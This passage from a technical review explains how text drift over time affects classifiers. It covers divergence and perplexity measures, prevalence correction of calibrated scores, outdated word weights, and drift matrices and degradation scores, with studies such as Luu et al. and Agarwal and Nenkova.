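Frequency measures use how often each word occurs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon formulas for label mixes also work for words, with each word's share of the running text replacing each label's share of the documents. Zero shares are rare with labels but unavoidable with words. "Screen" has a share of zero in 1980, so the KL divergence of 2012 from 1980 is infinite. A single misspelling found only in the newer texts would also make it infinite.

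Smoothing (adding a small constant to every count) avoids this, but the result depends on the constant, as it does with labels. KL is 0.49 nats if we add 1 to all twelve counts in the table and 1.41 nats if we add 0.01, so values from different papers are comparable only if the smoothing matches. The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no smoothing and is 0.139 nats here. Very frequent words contribute a lot to both measures, so a burst of a word like "Kavanaugh", which readers notice but which is a tiny share of all tokens, barely changes them. Both measures also treat synonyms as unrelated words. If patent lawyers replaced "screen" with "display", the divergence would be as large as if they had started writing about a different invention.

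Embeddings handle synonyms better than word counts do. A language model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and documents with similar content get similar embeddings. Averaging the embeddings for a year gives a centroid, and the distance between two years' centroids measures how far the average document has moved. This distance has no natural unit, depends on the embedding model, and can miss a change that moves documents in opposite directions. If half of the comments in a dataset became friendlier and half more hostile, the centroid might stay where it was.

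Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | context))

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. A simple model ignores context and predicts each word from its overall frequency. Trained on the 1980 counts with 1 added to each, it has a perplexity of 3.67 on the 1980 words and 6.74 on the 2012 words. Part of that increase is not due to drift, because the 2012 sample contains more distinct words and is harder for any model to predict. A model trained the same way on the 2012 counts still has a perplexity of 4.07 on the 2012 words. The fair comparison is between 6.74 and 4.07, because both models were tested on the same text.

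The perplexity of a language model that uses context also reflects changes in grammar, phrasing and facts. *Mind the Gap* (2021) reports on eleven models trained on equal amounts of text, with the training period moved back six months at a time, as far as September 2012. On text from 2018 and 2019, perplexity kept rising as the training period moved further back. Röttger and Pierrehumbert found a similar pattern over months, and also that models did better on text from before the training period than on text from equally long after it. A symmetric measure such as the Jaccard index or the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot show that difference.

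### Drift inside web corpora

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) applied many of these measures to three language-model training datasets: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC v1 (2013–2024). All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but each filters out poor text by its own rules. In all three, documents grew longer and more compressible. The mix of tokens, parts of speech and topics moved away from that of 2013 almost continuously, as did the centroids of the document embeddings.

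Distances between centroids are hard to interpret, so Thomas and colleagues compared how far the centroids drifted with how far apart the collections were in 2013. Drift within a single collection reached roughly the whole distance between DCLM and Nemotron, and about half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Roughly a decade of drift can therefore matter as much as choosing a different collection, at least when the two collections start fairly close together. The typical distance from a document to its near neighbours changed by less than a tenth as much as the centroid did, so the documents had moved without spreading out much.

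Some of this drift comes from changes in what Common Crawl collects. The sharpest yearly changes in topics came in 2017, when the number of websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. Common Crawl had just begun to include pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Text is also dated by when it was crawled, so a page from 2010 that was saved in 2020 counts as text from 2020. That probably makes the measured drift smaller than the drift in newly written text. Language models do not explain the long-term trend, because phrases typical of their output became more common only after ChatGPT's release, years after the other trends began.

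Thomas and colleagues also trained a 411-million-parameter language model on each year of each collection and tested it on the other years. They calculated each model's excess loss, which is its loss (the logarithm of perplexity) minus the loss of a model trained on the test year. This subtraction removes differences in difficulty between years. In the patent example, the excess loss is ln(6.74/4.07), about 0.51 nats. In the web collections, it grew steadily with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger when models were tested on later text than on earlier text.

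### Do text distances predict performance?

Text distances need no labels, so if they predicted how well a classifier will do, developers could estimate its loss of performance before paying anyone to annotate new documents. Alkhalifa and colleagues tested this on three collections. They trained a classifier on each year, tested it on every year and correlated its macro F1 with four measures. They kept the label mix constant so that label drift could not affect the scores.

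| Correlation with macro F1 | Gender-equality tweets, 2014–2019 | Sentiment tweets, 2013–2020 | Book reviews, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity score | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Jaccard index | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Similarity of weighted word frequencies | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Information rate | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Alkhalifa and colleagues recommend the familiarity score because it is the most consistent. That is reasonable, but the correlations are moderate, with familiarity accounting for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in macro F1. The Jaccard index did better on two of the three collections. The evidence is also weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because the 36 pairs of years from six years of tweets reuse the same six training sets. The results for information rate are odd. It measures how unpredictable the test words are, given the training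 texts, so it should be high when F1 is low.

The time between training and test data is a poor substitute for these measures, as the book reviews show. Their vocabulary shrank over the years, so the early reviews used for training already contained most of the words in later ones. Familiarity was highest for the earliest training years and the latest test years, and performance on future reviews held steady or improved. In the two Twitter collections, by contrast, about 60% of distinct words appeared in only one year, and familiarity fell as the gap between training and test years grew.

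Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, set a harder test by trying to predict accuracy itself. They split drift into three parts and measured each for a single new text x against the training data:

- Vocabulary drift is the average of −ln P(w) over the content words of x, where P(w) is the word's share of the content words in the training data.
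- Structural drift is the same kind of average for parts of speech, with each one predicted from the four before it. "The minister resigned in disgrace" and "A dog barked at night" have the same structure although they share no words.
- Semantic drift is the average distance between the embeddings of a content word in x and in the training data.

They fine-tuned a language model to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, training it on reviews from a single product category or a single year between 2001 and 2015. On labelled reviews from that category or year, they fitted a formula that uses the drift measures to estimate how likely the model is to classify a review correctly. They then averaged the formula's estimates over reviews from another category or a later year to predict the model's accuracy there. The table shows the error of these predictions as a percentage of the error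 from assuming that accuracy stays the same, so anything above 100% is worse than not measuring drift.

| Measure | Other product categories | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of tokens | 98.4% | 106.2% |
| Cross-entropy of tokens | 71.4% | 97.3% |
| Embedding distance, before fine-tuning | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Embedding distance, after fine-tuning | 81.9% | 236.7% |
| Vocabulary drift | 51.8% | 105.8% |
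| Structural drift | 91.4% | 146.1% |
| Semantic drift | 58.4% | 110.4% |
| Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift together | 52.4% | 84.8% |

Using vocabulary drift to predict changes in accuracy nearly halved the prediction error between product categories but slightly increased it across years. Five of the seven single measures did worse across years than assuming no change. The three parts together did better than that assumption, but only by about 15%. This is a weak test of temporal drift because accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average in later years, leaving little to predict. Chang and colleagues had also balanced product categories and ratings within every year, which removed two likely sources of change.

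Embedding distance after fine-tuning had by far the largest error across years but was the best at ranking individual reviews. Its AUC for separating later reviews the model got right from those it got wrong was 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the three parts together. A developer could use it to choose which documents a person should check, but not to estimate the classifier's accuracy.

A more basic reason these predictions are unreliable is that all the measures compare texts without their labels, while a classifier is affected only by changes that bear on the choice between labels. Röttger and Pierrehumbert's task was to identify which of five political forums a comment came from. Extra training on news from the right month made BERT better at predicting words but left macro F1 practically unchanged, at 46.1 out of 100 compared with 46.0. Its predictions improved most for names like "Kavanaugh",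 which did little to distinguish the forums because all five were discussing him. About a third of the word pieces with the most improved predictions appeared in only one forum in a given month, but on average each appeared in barely more than one comment.

The similarity between labels' vocabularies is a more direct measure of how easily a classifier can tell the labels apart. D'hondt and colleagues measured it for their patent categories and found that the four largest other categories became neither more nor less similar to "Basic Electric Elements" over 24 years, even though new terms kept appearing. "Information Storage", a smaller category, became less similar, which should make the two easier to tell apart. They also cite a 2004 study of biomedical documents by Cohen and others, in which accuracy dropped clearly on newer articles because the way the categories overlapped had changed,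 not because of new terms.

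## How changed data turn into wrong predictions

A classifier chooses labels by the same rule until somebody retrains it. Label drift can make that rule wrong even if people's writing stays the same, which makes it the easiest change to trace from the data to an error.

### The old prevalence inside a score

Consider an abuse filter that gives every post a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above 0.5. The scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 60% of the posts with a score of 0.60 are abusive. By Bayes' theorem, a calibrated score for label y and text x is:

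p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

The factor p(y) is the label's prevalence in the training data, so a score of 0.60 reflects both how typical the text is of abuse and how common abuse was in the training period.

Suppose the prevalence changes to p′(y) while the label shift assumption holds, so p(x|y) stays the same. The correct score is now:

p′(y|x) = p(x|y) · p′(y) / p′(x)

Solving the first equation for p(x|y) and substituting the result into the second gives:

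p′(y|x) = p(y|x) · [p′(y) / p(y)] · [p(x) / p′(x)]

The last factor is the same for every label, so we can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p′(y) / p(y)

Suppose 20% of posts were abusive in training and 5% are now. For a post with a score of 0.60, the formula gives 0.60 × 0.05/0.20 = 0.15 for abuse and 0.40 × 0.95/0.80 = 0.475 for harmless. Dividing 0.15 by the total of 0.625 gives a corrected score of 0.24. Without the correction, the filter still outputs 0.60 and flags the post. It now wrongly flags 76 out of 100 such posts, up from 40.

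Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a simple procedure for correcting a classifier's outputs when class prevalence differs from that in the training data. One of their examples is the case-control study, where the training data never had the real-world prevalence. They report that the correction can improve accuracy significantly. It requires the new prevalence, which usually has to be estimated from unlabelled text.

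The calculation is simpler with odds, which are the probability of abuse divided by the probability of no abuse. A score of 0.60 means odds of 1.5. At 20% prevalence, the odds before reading the post are 0.25, so the text multiplies them by 6. At 5% prevalence, the starting odds are 1/19, and multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6/19, or a score of 0.24. With two labels, the correction multiplies every post's odds by the same number, so it keeps their ranking the same. It has the same effect as raising the filter's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.83.

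Uncorrected scores are also wrong on average. According to *Shift Happens* (2019), after label proportions change, a model tends to overestimate the probabilities of some labels and underestimate those of others. The error can be large. Suppose a filter looks only for a phrase that occurs in 10% of abusive posts and 1% of harmless ones. If abuse falls from 20% to 5% of posts, the filter's average score falls only from 20% to 19%.

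Deliberately rebalancing a training set affects scores in the same way as drift. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for adjusting the share of negative examples in training so that a two-label classifier makes the best decisions when some mistakes are worse than others. If developers train a filter on equal numbers of abusive and harmless posts, p(y) in the correction is 0.5, however common abuse was in the stream those posts came from.

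The correction can also fail if the filter is overconfident. If it gives 0.95 to posts of which only 60% are abusive, the formula lowers the score to 0.80, although it should be 0.24. The correction can do harm when the label shift assumption is wrong. Suppose 1,000 posts from an election campaign included 150 insults against candidates and 50 racist posts. One phrase occurred in 30 of the racist posts and 20 of the harmless ones, so posts with the phrase correctly scored 0.60. After the election, the insults stop, and 1,000 posts include 50 racist and 950 harmless ones. The phrase now occurs in 30 racist posts and about 24 harmless ones, so the score should be 0.56. The formula gives 0.24 because abuse as a whole has fallen from 20% to 5%, even though racist posts are as common as before, and the filter would let those with the phrase through.

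### Word weights that go out of date

Naive Bayes, an old and simple kind of classifier, shows how changes in wording cause errors. It gives each word w a weight for label y:

weight(w) = ln [P(w|y) / P(w|not y)]

Here P(w|y) is the share of documents with label y that contain w. To score a document, the classifier adds the weights of the document's words to the logarithm of the label's starting odds. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another among documents with the same label.

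A word that occurs in 3% of abusive posts and 0.5% of harmless ones has a weight of ln 6, or 1.79. If it is the only informative word in a post and 20% of posts are abusive, the post scores 0.60. The table shows how such a post scores after various changes if nobody retrains the classifier.

| Change since training | Score given | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Abuse falls to 5% of posts | 0.60 | 0.24 |
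| The word's rates become 1% and 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Both of these | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A new word with rates of 3% and 0.5% replaces the old one | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When an informative word disappears, its weight stays in the classifier but no longer affects any document. Abusive posts that would have contained the word lose that evidence, and their scores fall towards the prevalence of 20%, so the filter misses more abuse. The loss matters less when a post contains other informative words. A post with three independent words of this strength scores 0.98 and would still score 0.90 after losing one, so short posts are more vulnerable than long ones.

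A new word carries no weight because the classifier never saw it in training, and most software ignores such words. Estimating their weights by smoothing can be worse. With 200 abusive and 800 harmless training posts, one common formula gives an unseen word a rate of 1/202 in abusive posts and 1/802 in harmless ones. The word then gets a log-ratio weight of 1.38 in favour of abuse, only because the abusive class has fewer training posts.

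If the word's link to abuse weakens, the classifier raises false alarms instead. When the word's rates become 1% and 0.5%, its weight should fall to ln 2, or 0.69, but the classifier still adds 1.79, so it flags posts of which only a third are abusive. If the word had become a third as common under both labels, its weight would still be correct, because the weight depends on the ratio between the two rates.

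Fukumoto, Ushiyama and colleagues, in *The Effect of Temporal-based Term Selection for Text Classification* (2014), give an example from the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi*. The name "Alcindo" appeared often in its sports articles in 1994, when the Brazilian footballer was one of the most popular players, but not after he retired in 1997. A classifier trained on articles from 1994 would give "Alcindo" a large weight for sports. In later years that weight would be harmless but useless, and the names of newer players would have no weight. Fukumoto and colleagues found that words such as "baseball", "game" and "player" were typical of sports across the whole training period, whereas "Sydney" was typical of sports in 2000, the year the city hosted the Olympics.

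Fukumoto and colleagues trained classifiers on articles from 1991 to 2000 and tested them on other articles from the same decade, from 2001 and from 2010. Every test set contained equal numbers of articles from six categories, so changes in label frequency cannot explain the results. For one classifier, F1 for sports fell from 0.892 on articles from the same decade to 0.851 on those from 2010, while F1 for arts fell from 0.801 to 0.340. Fukumoto and colleagues don't explain the drop in arts. Changes in vocabulary may be responsible, but the newspaper may also have changed which articles it filed under arts.

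A word can also switch labels. In early 1995, "earthquake" occurred more often in *Mainichi*'s science articles than in its international ones. In 2005, after an earthquake off Sumatra, it occurred more often in the international ones. This does more damage than a word disappearing, because the old weight now favours the wrong label. If a word's rates under two equally common labels are 3% and 0.5% and then swap, the old classifier gives an article containing the word a score of 0.86 for the old label, when the correct score is 0.14.

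Training on many years at once doesn't solve this problem, because the classifier learns an average that may be wrong for each year. Liebscher and Belew (2005), in *Temporal Feature Modification for Retrospective Categorization*, imagine sorting decades of articles from the *Los Angeles Times*. The name "Schwarzenegger" would point to sports in the 1970s, to entertainment in the 1980s and 1990s, and to politics or business after 2003. To test whether such words cause errors, they treated a word as a separate term in any year when its link to a category was unusually strong. On research papers about information retrieval, changing about 1% of the terms raised accuracy from 28.85% to 38.46%. This is limited evidence, because they tested on only a tenth of 520 papers, and the gain amounts to about five papers.

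A word's link to a label is also hard to measure. Salles, Rocha and colleagues, in *Automatic Document Classification Temporally Robust* (2010), discuss "pheromone" and "ant colony", which belonged almost only to the natural sciences until computer scientists developed ant colony optimisation. They track such changes with dominance, the share of documents containing a word that have a given label. But dominance also changes with the label mix. For a word that appears in 3% of abusive posts and 0.5% of other posts, dominance for the abusive label is 0.60 when 20% of posts are abusive and 0.24 when 5% are, although people use the word in the same way.

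### When two labels grow more alike

Labels can become harder to tell apart because they begin to share vocabulary. Araújo gives the example of crime and biology, which became more similar when investigators started using DNA analysis. Suppose "DNA" used to occur in 3% of biology articles and 0.5% of crime articles, and now occurs in 3% of both. A classifier trained on old articles will tend to put crime articles about DNA under biology. Retraining removes this bias by setting the word's weight to zero, but the word no longer helps to separate the two labels. If nothing else distinguishes them, even the best possible classifier is less accurate than before.

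To measure similarity, Araújo listed the most informative words for each subject in each year, weighted them by frequency and calculated the cosine between two subjects' lists. The cosine ranges from 0, when the lists share no words, to 1, when they have the same words in the same proportions. In MedLine, "Aids" and "Toxicology" had been growing more similar since the 1970s. Similarity can also fall. In the ACM collection, "Data" and "Computing Milieux" were least alike between 1996 and 1998, so a classifier trained on all years would have treated them as more similar than they were in that period.

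Some labels are much more stable than others. Araújo measured the similarity between each pair of subjects and calculated its standard deviation over the years. For "Cancer", the standard deviation was between 0.03 and 0.05 with every other subject except "Aids", where it was 0.16. For the pair of complementary medicine and history, it was 0.21. A single figure for a whole collection would hide these differences.

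### Experiments on the separate effects

In *Understanding temporal aspects in document classification*, Mourão, Rocha and colleagues (2008) distinguish three "temporal effects". The class distribution effect is label drift. The term distribution effect is a change in the links between words and labels, which is narrower than vocabulary drift. The class similarity effect is a change in how much the labels' vocabularies overlap. Co-author Araújo describes the experiments in detail in the 2008 thesis.

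Araújo first had to separate the effect of time from that of sample size, because the support vector machine (SVM) in the experiments became more accurate with more training documents. An SVM looks for the boundary that separates two labels by the widest margin. Araújo therefore drew the same number of documents from every year. In most years, training on documents from the test year gave higher accuracy than training on an equal-sized mixture of all years. This is good evidence that time affects accuracy, but it does not show which of the three effects is responsible.

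The experiment with 25%, 50% and 75% mixes of two subjects isolated the class distribution effect, because all its documents came from a single year and the wording had no time to change. To study term distribution, Araújo compared each subject's most informative words in different years. "Aids" had the fastest-changing vocabulary in MedLine and "Cancer" the slowest. To study class similarity, Araújo compared different subjects' words within each year, using equal numbers of documents per subject. Neither of these two experiments ran a classifier, so they show that the texts changed but not how much the changes reduced accuracy. Araújo concludes that all three effects strongly influence accuracy, but only the class distribution experiment tested this directly for a single effect. Salles, Cardoso and colleagues call the 2008 analysis qualitative in *Tackling Temporal Effects in Automatic Document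 Classification* (2011).

Salles tried to measure the effects in a master's dissertation, using a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors. Three factors at two levels each give eight combinations, and researchers repeat each one to estimate chance variation. This design can detect interactions that testing each factor alone would miss. Suppose accuracy is 80% with little drift of any kind, 75% with strong label drift and 74% with strong changes in wording. If the two losses added up, accuracy would be 69% with both. If it is 60% instead, the extra nine-point loss comes from an interaction.

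In *Automatic Document Classification Temporally Robust*, a dissertation summary with the same title as the 2010 paper, Salles, Gonçalves and Rocha report results for the ACM and MedLine collections and for AG-NEWS, a collection of news articles. They tested an SVM, naive Bayes, Rocchio and k-nearest neighbours (KNN). Rocchio averages the training documents of each label and chooses the label whose average is closest to the new document. KNN finds the training documents most similar to the new document and chooses the most common label among them.

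The temporal effects reduced the performance of all four classifiers, more on ACM and AG-NEWS than on MedLine, where all three effects were weakest. Changes in wording were strongest in AG-NEWS. For each effect, the table lists the classifiers from most to least affected.

| Effect | ACM | MedLine | AG-NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class distribution | SVM, then the other three tied | Rocchio, SVM, naive Bayes, KNN | Rocchio and KNN tied, then SVM and naive Bayes tied |
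| Class similarity | SVM, then KNN and Rocchio tied, then naive Bayes | Rocchio, then SVM and naive Bayes tied, then KNN | Rocchio, KNN and naive Bayes tied, then SVM |
| Term distribution | All four tied | SVM, then the other three tied | Rocchio, naive Bayes, KNN, SVM |

(The summary doesn't define the "greater than" sign in its rankings. Its caption suggests that the sign means a larger impact, which is how the table here reads it.)

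Salles and colleagues say that the SVM was more robust to changes in wording than to the other two effects. The rankings don't show that it is generally more robust to those changes than other classifiers, because it came first on MedLine but last on AG-NEWS. Reversing the meaning of the sign would only swap those two ranks. Their broader conclusion, that the impact depends on both the collection and the classifier, is much better supported. It led them to try weighting training documents by their distance in time from the test document.

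The effects are also difficult to separate because the similarity between two labels depends on the words used under each, so it cannot change unless the words change too. The words can change without affecting similarity, since two labels can both replace their vocabularies and remain equally distinct. The summary leaves the details of how Salles isolated the factors to the dissertation, but no procedure could make class similarity fully independent of term distribution. *A quantitative analysis of the temporal effects on automatic text classification* (Salles, Rocha and colleagues, 2016) is a longer study, again with three collections and four well-known algorithms.

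### From word counts to language models

The rankings of these four classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. The classifiers relied on word counts and learned about words only from the labelled documents, so they treated "screen" and "display" as unrelated unless the two occurred in similar documents. A language model has already learned from much other text that the words are related. If patent lawyers switch from one to the other, a fine-tuned language model can often apply what it learned about the old word, while naive Bayes has to learn the new word from labelled documents. The language model can also use context, so an unfamiliar name in a sentence about goals and penalties may not cause an error.

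This advantage has limits. A model whose training data ended before a television contestant became a target of abuse will have learned little about the contestant's name, which is consistent with the mistakes that Jin and colleagues found on tweets about *My Kitchen Rules*. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new associations that go out of date. A model fine-tuned on those tweets could learn to associate the name "kat" with abuse, and would then be prone to wrongly flag tweets about other people called Kat once the programme was over.

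Shared vocabulary still matters for neural classifiers. Alkhalifa and colleagues measured the correlations between word overlap and macro F1 using a neural network with contextual embeddings. They found that, judged by true and false positive rates, the network did best on both Twitter collections when the training and test years were the same, but did best on the book reviews when they were eleven or more years apart.

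A language model fine-tuned on labelled posts has almost the same prevalence problem, because it also learns how common each label was. The correction from 0.60 to 0.24 therefore applies to its scores too, provided they are calibrated. But when developers prompt a large language model without labelled examples, they have no labelled training set from which to calculate p(y). The model may still favour one label, but developers would need labelled documents to find out how strongly.

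When the texts under two labels grow more alike, any model will find the labels harder to tell apart. A language model may lose less accuracy because it may use differences in phrasing or context that word counts miss. But if the texts become indistinguishable, the best any classifier can do is choose the more common label.

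## How much performance is lost over the years

Outdated word weights and label proportions cause a classifier to make more mistakes on newer texts. To measure how many more, researchers train classifiers on documents from different periods and compare their scores across those periods.

### The drift matrix

A drift matrix is a table of these scores, with a row for each training period and a column for each test period. The smallest useful matrix has two rows and two columns. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to tell from a single tweet whether a US politician was a Republican or a Democrat. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

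| | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| Trained on 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The first row shows the same classifier tested on tweets from successive years. Without retraining, its score falls by 43.0 points in five years. The last column compares classifiers on the same test tweets, and the one with old training data scores 29.6 points below the one with current data. The two losses differ because even an up-to-date classifier did worse in 2020 than in 2015.

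Write Mᵢⱼ for the score of a classifier trained on period i and tested on period j. The loss along a row then splits into two parts:

Mᵢᵢ − Mᵢⱼ = (Mᵢᵢ − Mⱼⱼ) + (Mⱼⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)

43.0 = 13.4 + 29.6

The 13.4 points reflect how much harder the task had become, even with current training data. The 29.6 points were lost because the training data was outdated, and only these can be recovered by training on current tweets. The old classifier had become no better than tossing a coin, which gives a macro F1 of about 49 when one party writes twice as many tweets as the other.

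### Choices that change the answer

Luu and colleagues fixed the test period to remove differences in difficulty between periods. Testing a fixed classifier on different periods leaves those differences in, but it is the only way to see how the classifier's score changes in use. Agarwal and Nenkova, in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2022), point out that many studies test only on the last year. Such a study cannot show whether a fixed classifier gets worse, and its result depends on a year that may be unusual. For example, after Twitter raised its character limit, tweets from 2018 were longer and contained more names than earlier ones. Testing on several periods reduces the effect of any one unusual year.

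Training each classifier on a single period, with the same number of documents from each period, prevents differences in the amount of data from affecting the results. If each classifier is trained on all past documents, later classifiers have more examples and may do better for that reason alone. Holzinger and Colletti accept this confound because organisations often retrain on everything they have. Alkhalifa and colleagues used equal label proportions in every period, which also prevents label drift from affecting the scores.

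Developers usually train several versions of a classifier and keep the one that does best on a small development set. Agarwal and Nenkova take this set from the training period, because labelled documents from later years would not be available in practice. They found that taking it from the test year could exaggerate the benefit of newer training data.

The scores on the diagonal of the matrix usually come from a random split within one period, so part of the drop from the diagonal to the next period is the usual gap between random and chronological splits. Agarwal and Nenkova avoid this problem by never testing a classifier on its own training period, although they did so because one of their datasets was too small to split further.

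### A slope in points per year

A matrix with many periods is hard to take in at a glance, so Luu and colleagues summarise it with a temporal degradation (TD) score. Let S(t′→t) be the score of a classifier trained on period t′ and tested on period t. For each test period, they calculate:

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] · sign(t′ − t)

D is zero when the training and test periods match. If mismatched training data reduces the score, D is negative for older training data and positive for newer data, so losses in both directions form one rising line instead of a peak. Luu and colleagues fit a straight line to D by least squares, take the absolute value of its slope, and average the slopes over all test periods.

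For party tweets from 2015, D is 0 with training data from 2015 and 91.4 − 45.8 = 45.6 with training data from 2020, a slope of 45.6/5, or 9.12 points a year. For tweets from 2020, D rises from −29.6 to 0 over the same training years, a slope of 5.92. The two slopes average 7.52, close to the 7.72 that Luu and colleagues report using all the years in between.

The score is easy to interpret, but it averages the two directions. For someone using an old classifier on new tweets, the relevant figure is 5.92, not 9.12. Taking absolute values also makes random variation look like loss, because slopes of −0.3 in one test year and +0.3 in another average to 0.3 instead of zero. A small TD score is therefore weak evidence of any loss.

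### Eight tasks and one language model

Luu and colleagues applied the method to eight tasks, keeping training sets roughly equal in size within each task and averaging scores over five runs. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the sizes of the losses are now of historical interest, but the differences between tasks are still informative. The table shows how many macro F1 points are lost on each of the seven classification tasks, compared with a classifier trained on the test period.

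| Task | Periods | Trained on the first, tested on the last | Trained on the last, tested on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a politician's tweet | 2015, 2020 | 29.6 | 45.6 |
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 35.8 | 22.8 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–99, 2010–16 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| AI conference of a paper | 2009–11, 2018–20 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Framing of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
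| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014, 2019 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 2013, 2019 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The eighth task was summarising news. The TD score was 7.72 points a year for party affiliation, 5.46 for publishers, 0.98 for framing, 0.96 for types of name and 0.26 for Yelp ratings. At the Yelp rate, the loss over six years would be about 1.6 points, but the first and last years differ by at most 0.3, so much of the Yelp score is probably noise.

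Classifiers trained on recent texts also did worse on old ones, which matters to anyone labelling an archive. In five of the seven tasks, the loss was larger on newer texts than on older ones, but for party affiliation it was larger on older texts. Thomas and colleagues also found larger losses on newer texts for language models trained on web pages.

Tasks that use the same kind of text can lose performance at very different rates. Classifying politicians by party and classifying names by type both use tweets, but party classification lost about eight times as many points a year. In a tweet that mentions "my twin sister, Finola", the context shows that Finola is a person, whatever the year. A politician's party, however, may be apparent only from mentions of current people and issues.

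Party affiliation also had severe label drift. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020. This reversal alone can't explain a fall to chance performance, because a classifier that recognised 91% of each party's tweets would have the same macro F1 after the proportions swapped. The parties' changed roles may have mattered more. Republicans were the opposition party in 2015 and Democrats were in 2020, so criticism of the president would have been a sign of a different party. Luu and colleagues did not test this explanation or try to separate changes in language from changes in the task.

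Vocabulary overlap between periods, measured on the 10,000 most frequent terms of each, was higher for periods closer together. The correlation between overlap and performance was 0.84 for party affiliation, 0.14 for Yelp ratings and between 0.51 and 0.80 for the other tasks. The low figure for Yelp is unsurprising, since neither the vocabulary of its reviews nor performance on them changed much.

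### Deterioration and the gain from newer data

Agarwal and Nenkova distinguish two effects that can be measured with a drift matrix. Deterioration is the fall in a fixed classifier's score on later texts. Adaptation is the gain on a fixed set of texts from using newer training data. Their clearest example is the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. This task involves labelling words instead of whole documents, but the same reasoning applies. The table shows F1 for a system based on the language model RoBERTa.

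| Trained on | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2015 | – | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| 2016 | – | – | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| 2017 | – | – | – | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| 2018 | – | – | – | – | 80.0 |

Every system tested in more than one year scored higher in 2019 than in its first test year. The 2014 system's F1 rose by ten points, but it was the worst system available in every year with a newer alternative. Someone monitoring only its F1 might have concluded that it needed no attention.

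Agarwal and Nenkova subtract the first score in each row from the later ones and find a mean change of +3.2 points, so there was no deterioration. Subtracting the first score in each column from those below it gives a mean gain of 1.4 points from newer training data. Only this second result was statistically significant, and the test somewhat overstates its significance because the ten differences come from just five training sets.

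The jump in 2019 also shows that a period's difficulty depends on the classifier. RoBERTa scored about ten points higher on 2019 data than on 2018 data, whatever year its training data came from. A system using GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored only 1.4 to 3.0 points higher.

The other classification tasks were recognising negative Amazon reviews from 2001 to 2018 and assigning *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2004 to sections such as sports or business. Each period covers three years. The table compares systems that start from RoBERTa, GloVe or random numbers. Those that start from random numbers learn about words only from the labelled texts.

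| Task and starting point | Oldest training data, next period | Oldest training data, last period | Newest training data, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| News section, random | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |
| News section, GloVe | 73.0 | 68.4 | 78.1 |
| News section, RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |
| Negative reviews, random | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| Negative reviews, GloVe | 44.9 | 42.8 | 64.7 |
| Negative reviews, RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
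| Names in tweets, random | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| Names in tweets, GloVe | 55.2 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| Names in tweets, RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |

Without pretraining, all three systems deteriorated. With RoBERTa, only the news classifier deteriorated, although newer training data still helped in every task. The newer data helped less with RoBERTa. For reviews, the gain on the last period was 5.0 points, compared with about 22 for the other two starting points.

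These results may overstate how well old classifiers perform on later text. RoBERTa learned from text written as late as 2019, so a classifier fine-tuned on articles from the 1980s has also learned later names and phrases, which a real classifier from that decade could not have done. Agarwal and Nenkova argue that this overlap matters little, because the news classifier deteriorated despite it, and because results on reviews from 2016 to 2018 followed the same upward trend with GloVe, which was not trained on text from those years. This is reasonable evidence, but, as they acknowledge, a clean test would require pretraining the same model on text from different periods.

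### Does a closer fit decay faster?

Holzinger and Colletti compared many kinds of neural network to see which lose performance fastest. They trained each one on all documents up to a cutoff, moved the cutoff forward period by period, and summarised the matrix with three scores:

in-distribution = mean of Mᵢᵢ

future = mean of Mᵢⱼ for all j later than i

decay = in-distribution − future

For measures of error, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed so that positive decay always means a loss. In the party matrix, the in-distribution score is (91.4 + 78.0)/2 = 84.7 and the future score is 48.4, so the decay is 36.3. This is the average of the 43.0 points lost along the row and the 29.6 lost down the column, so decay mixes changes in difficulty with the loss caused by old training data.

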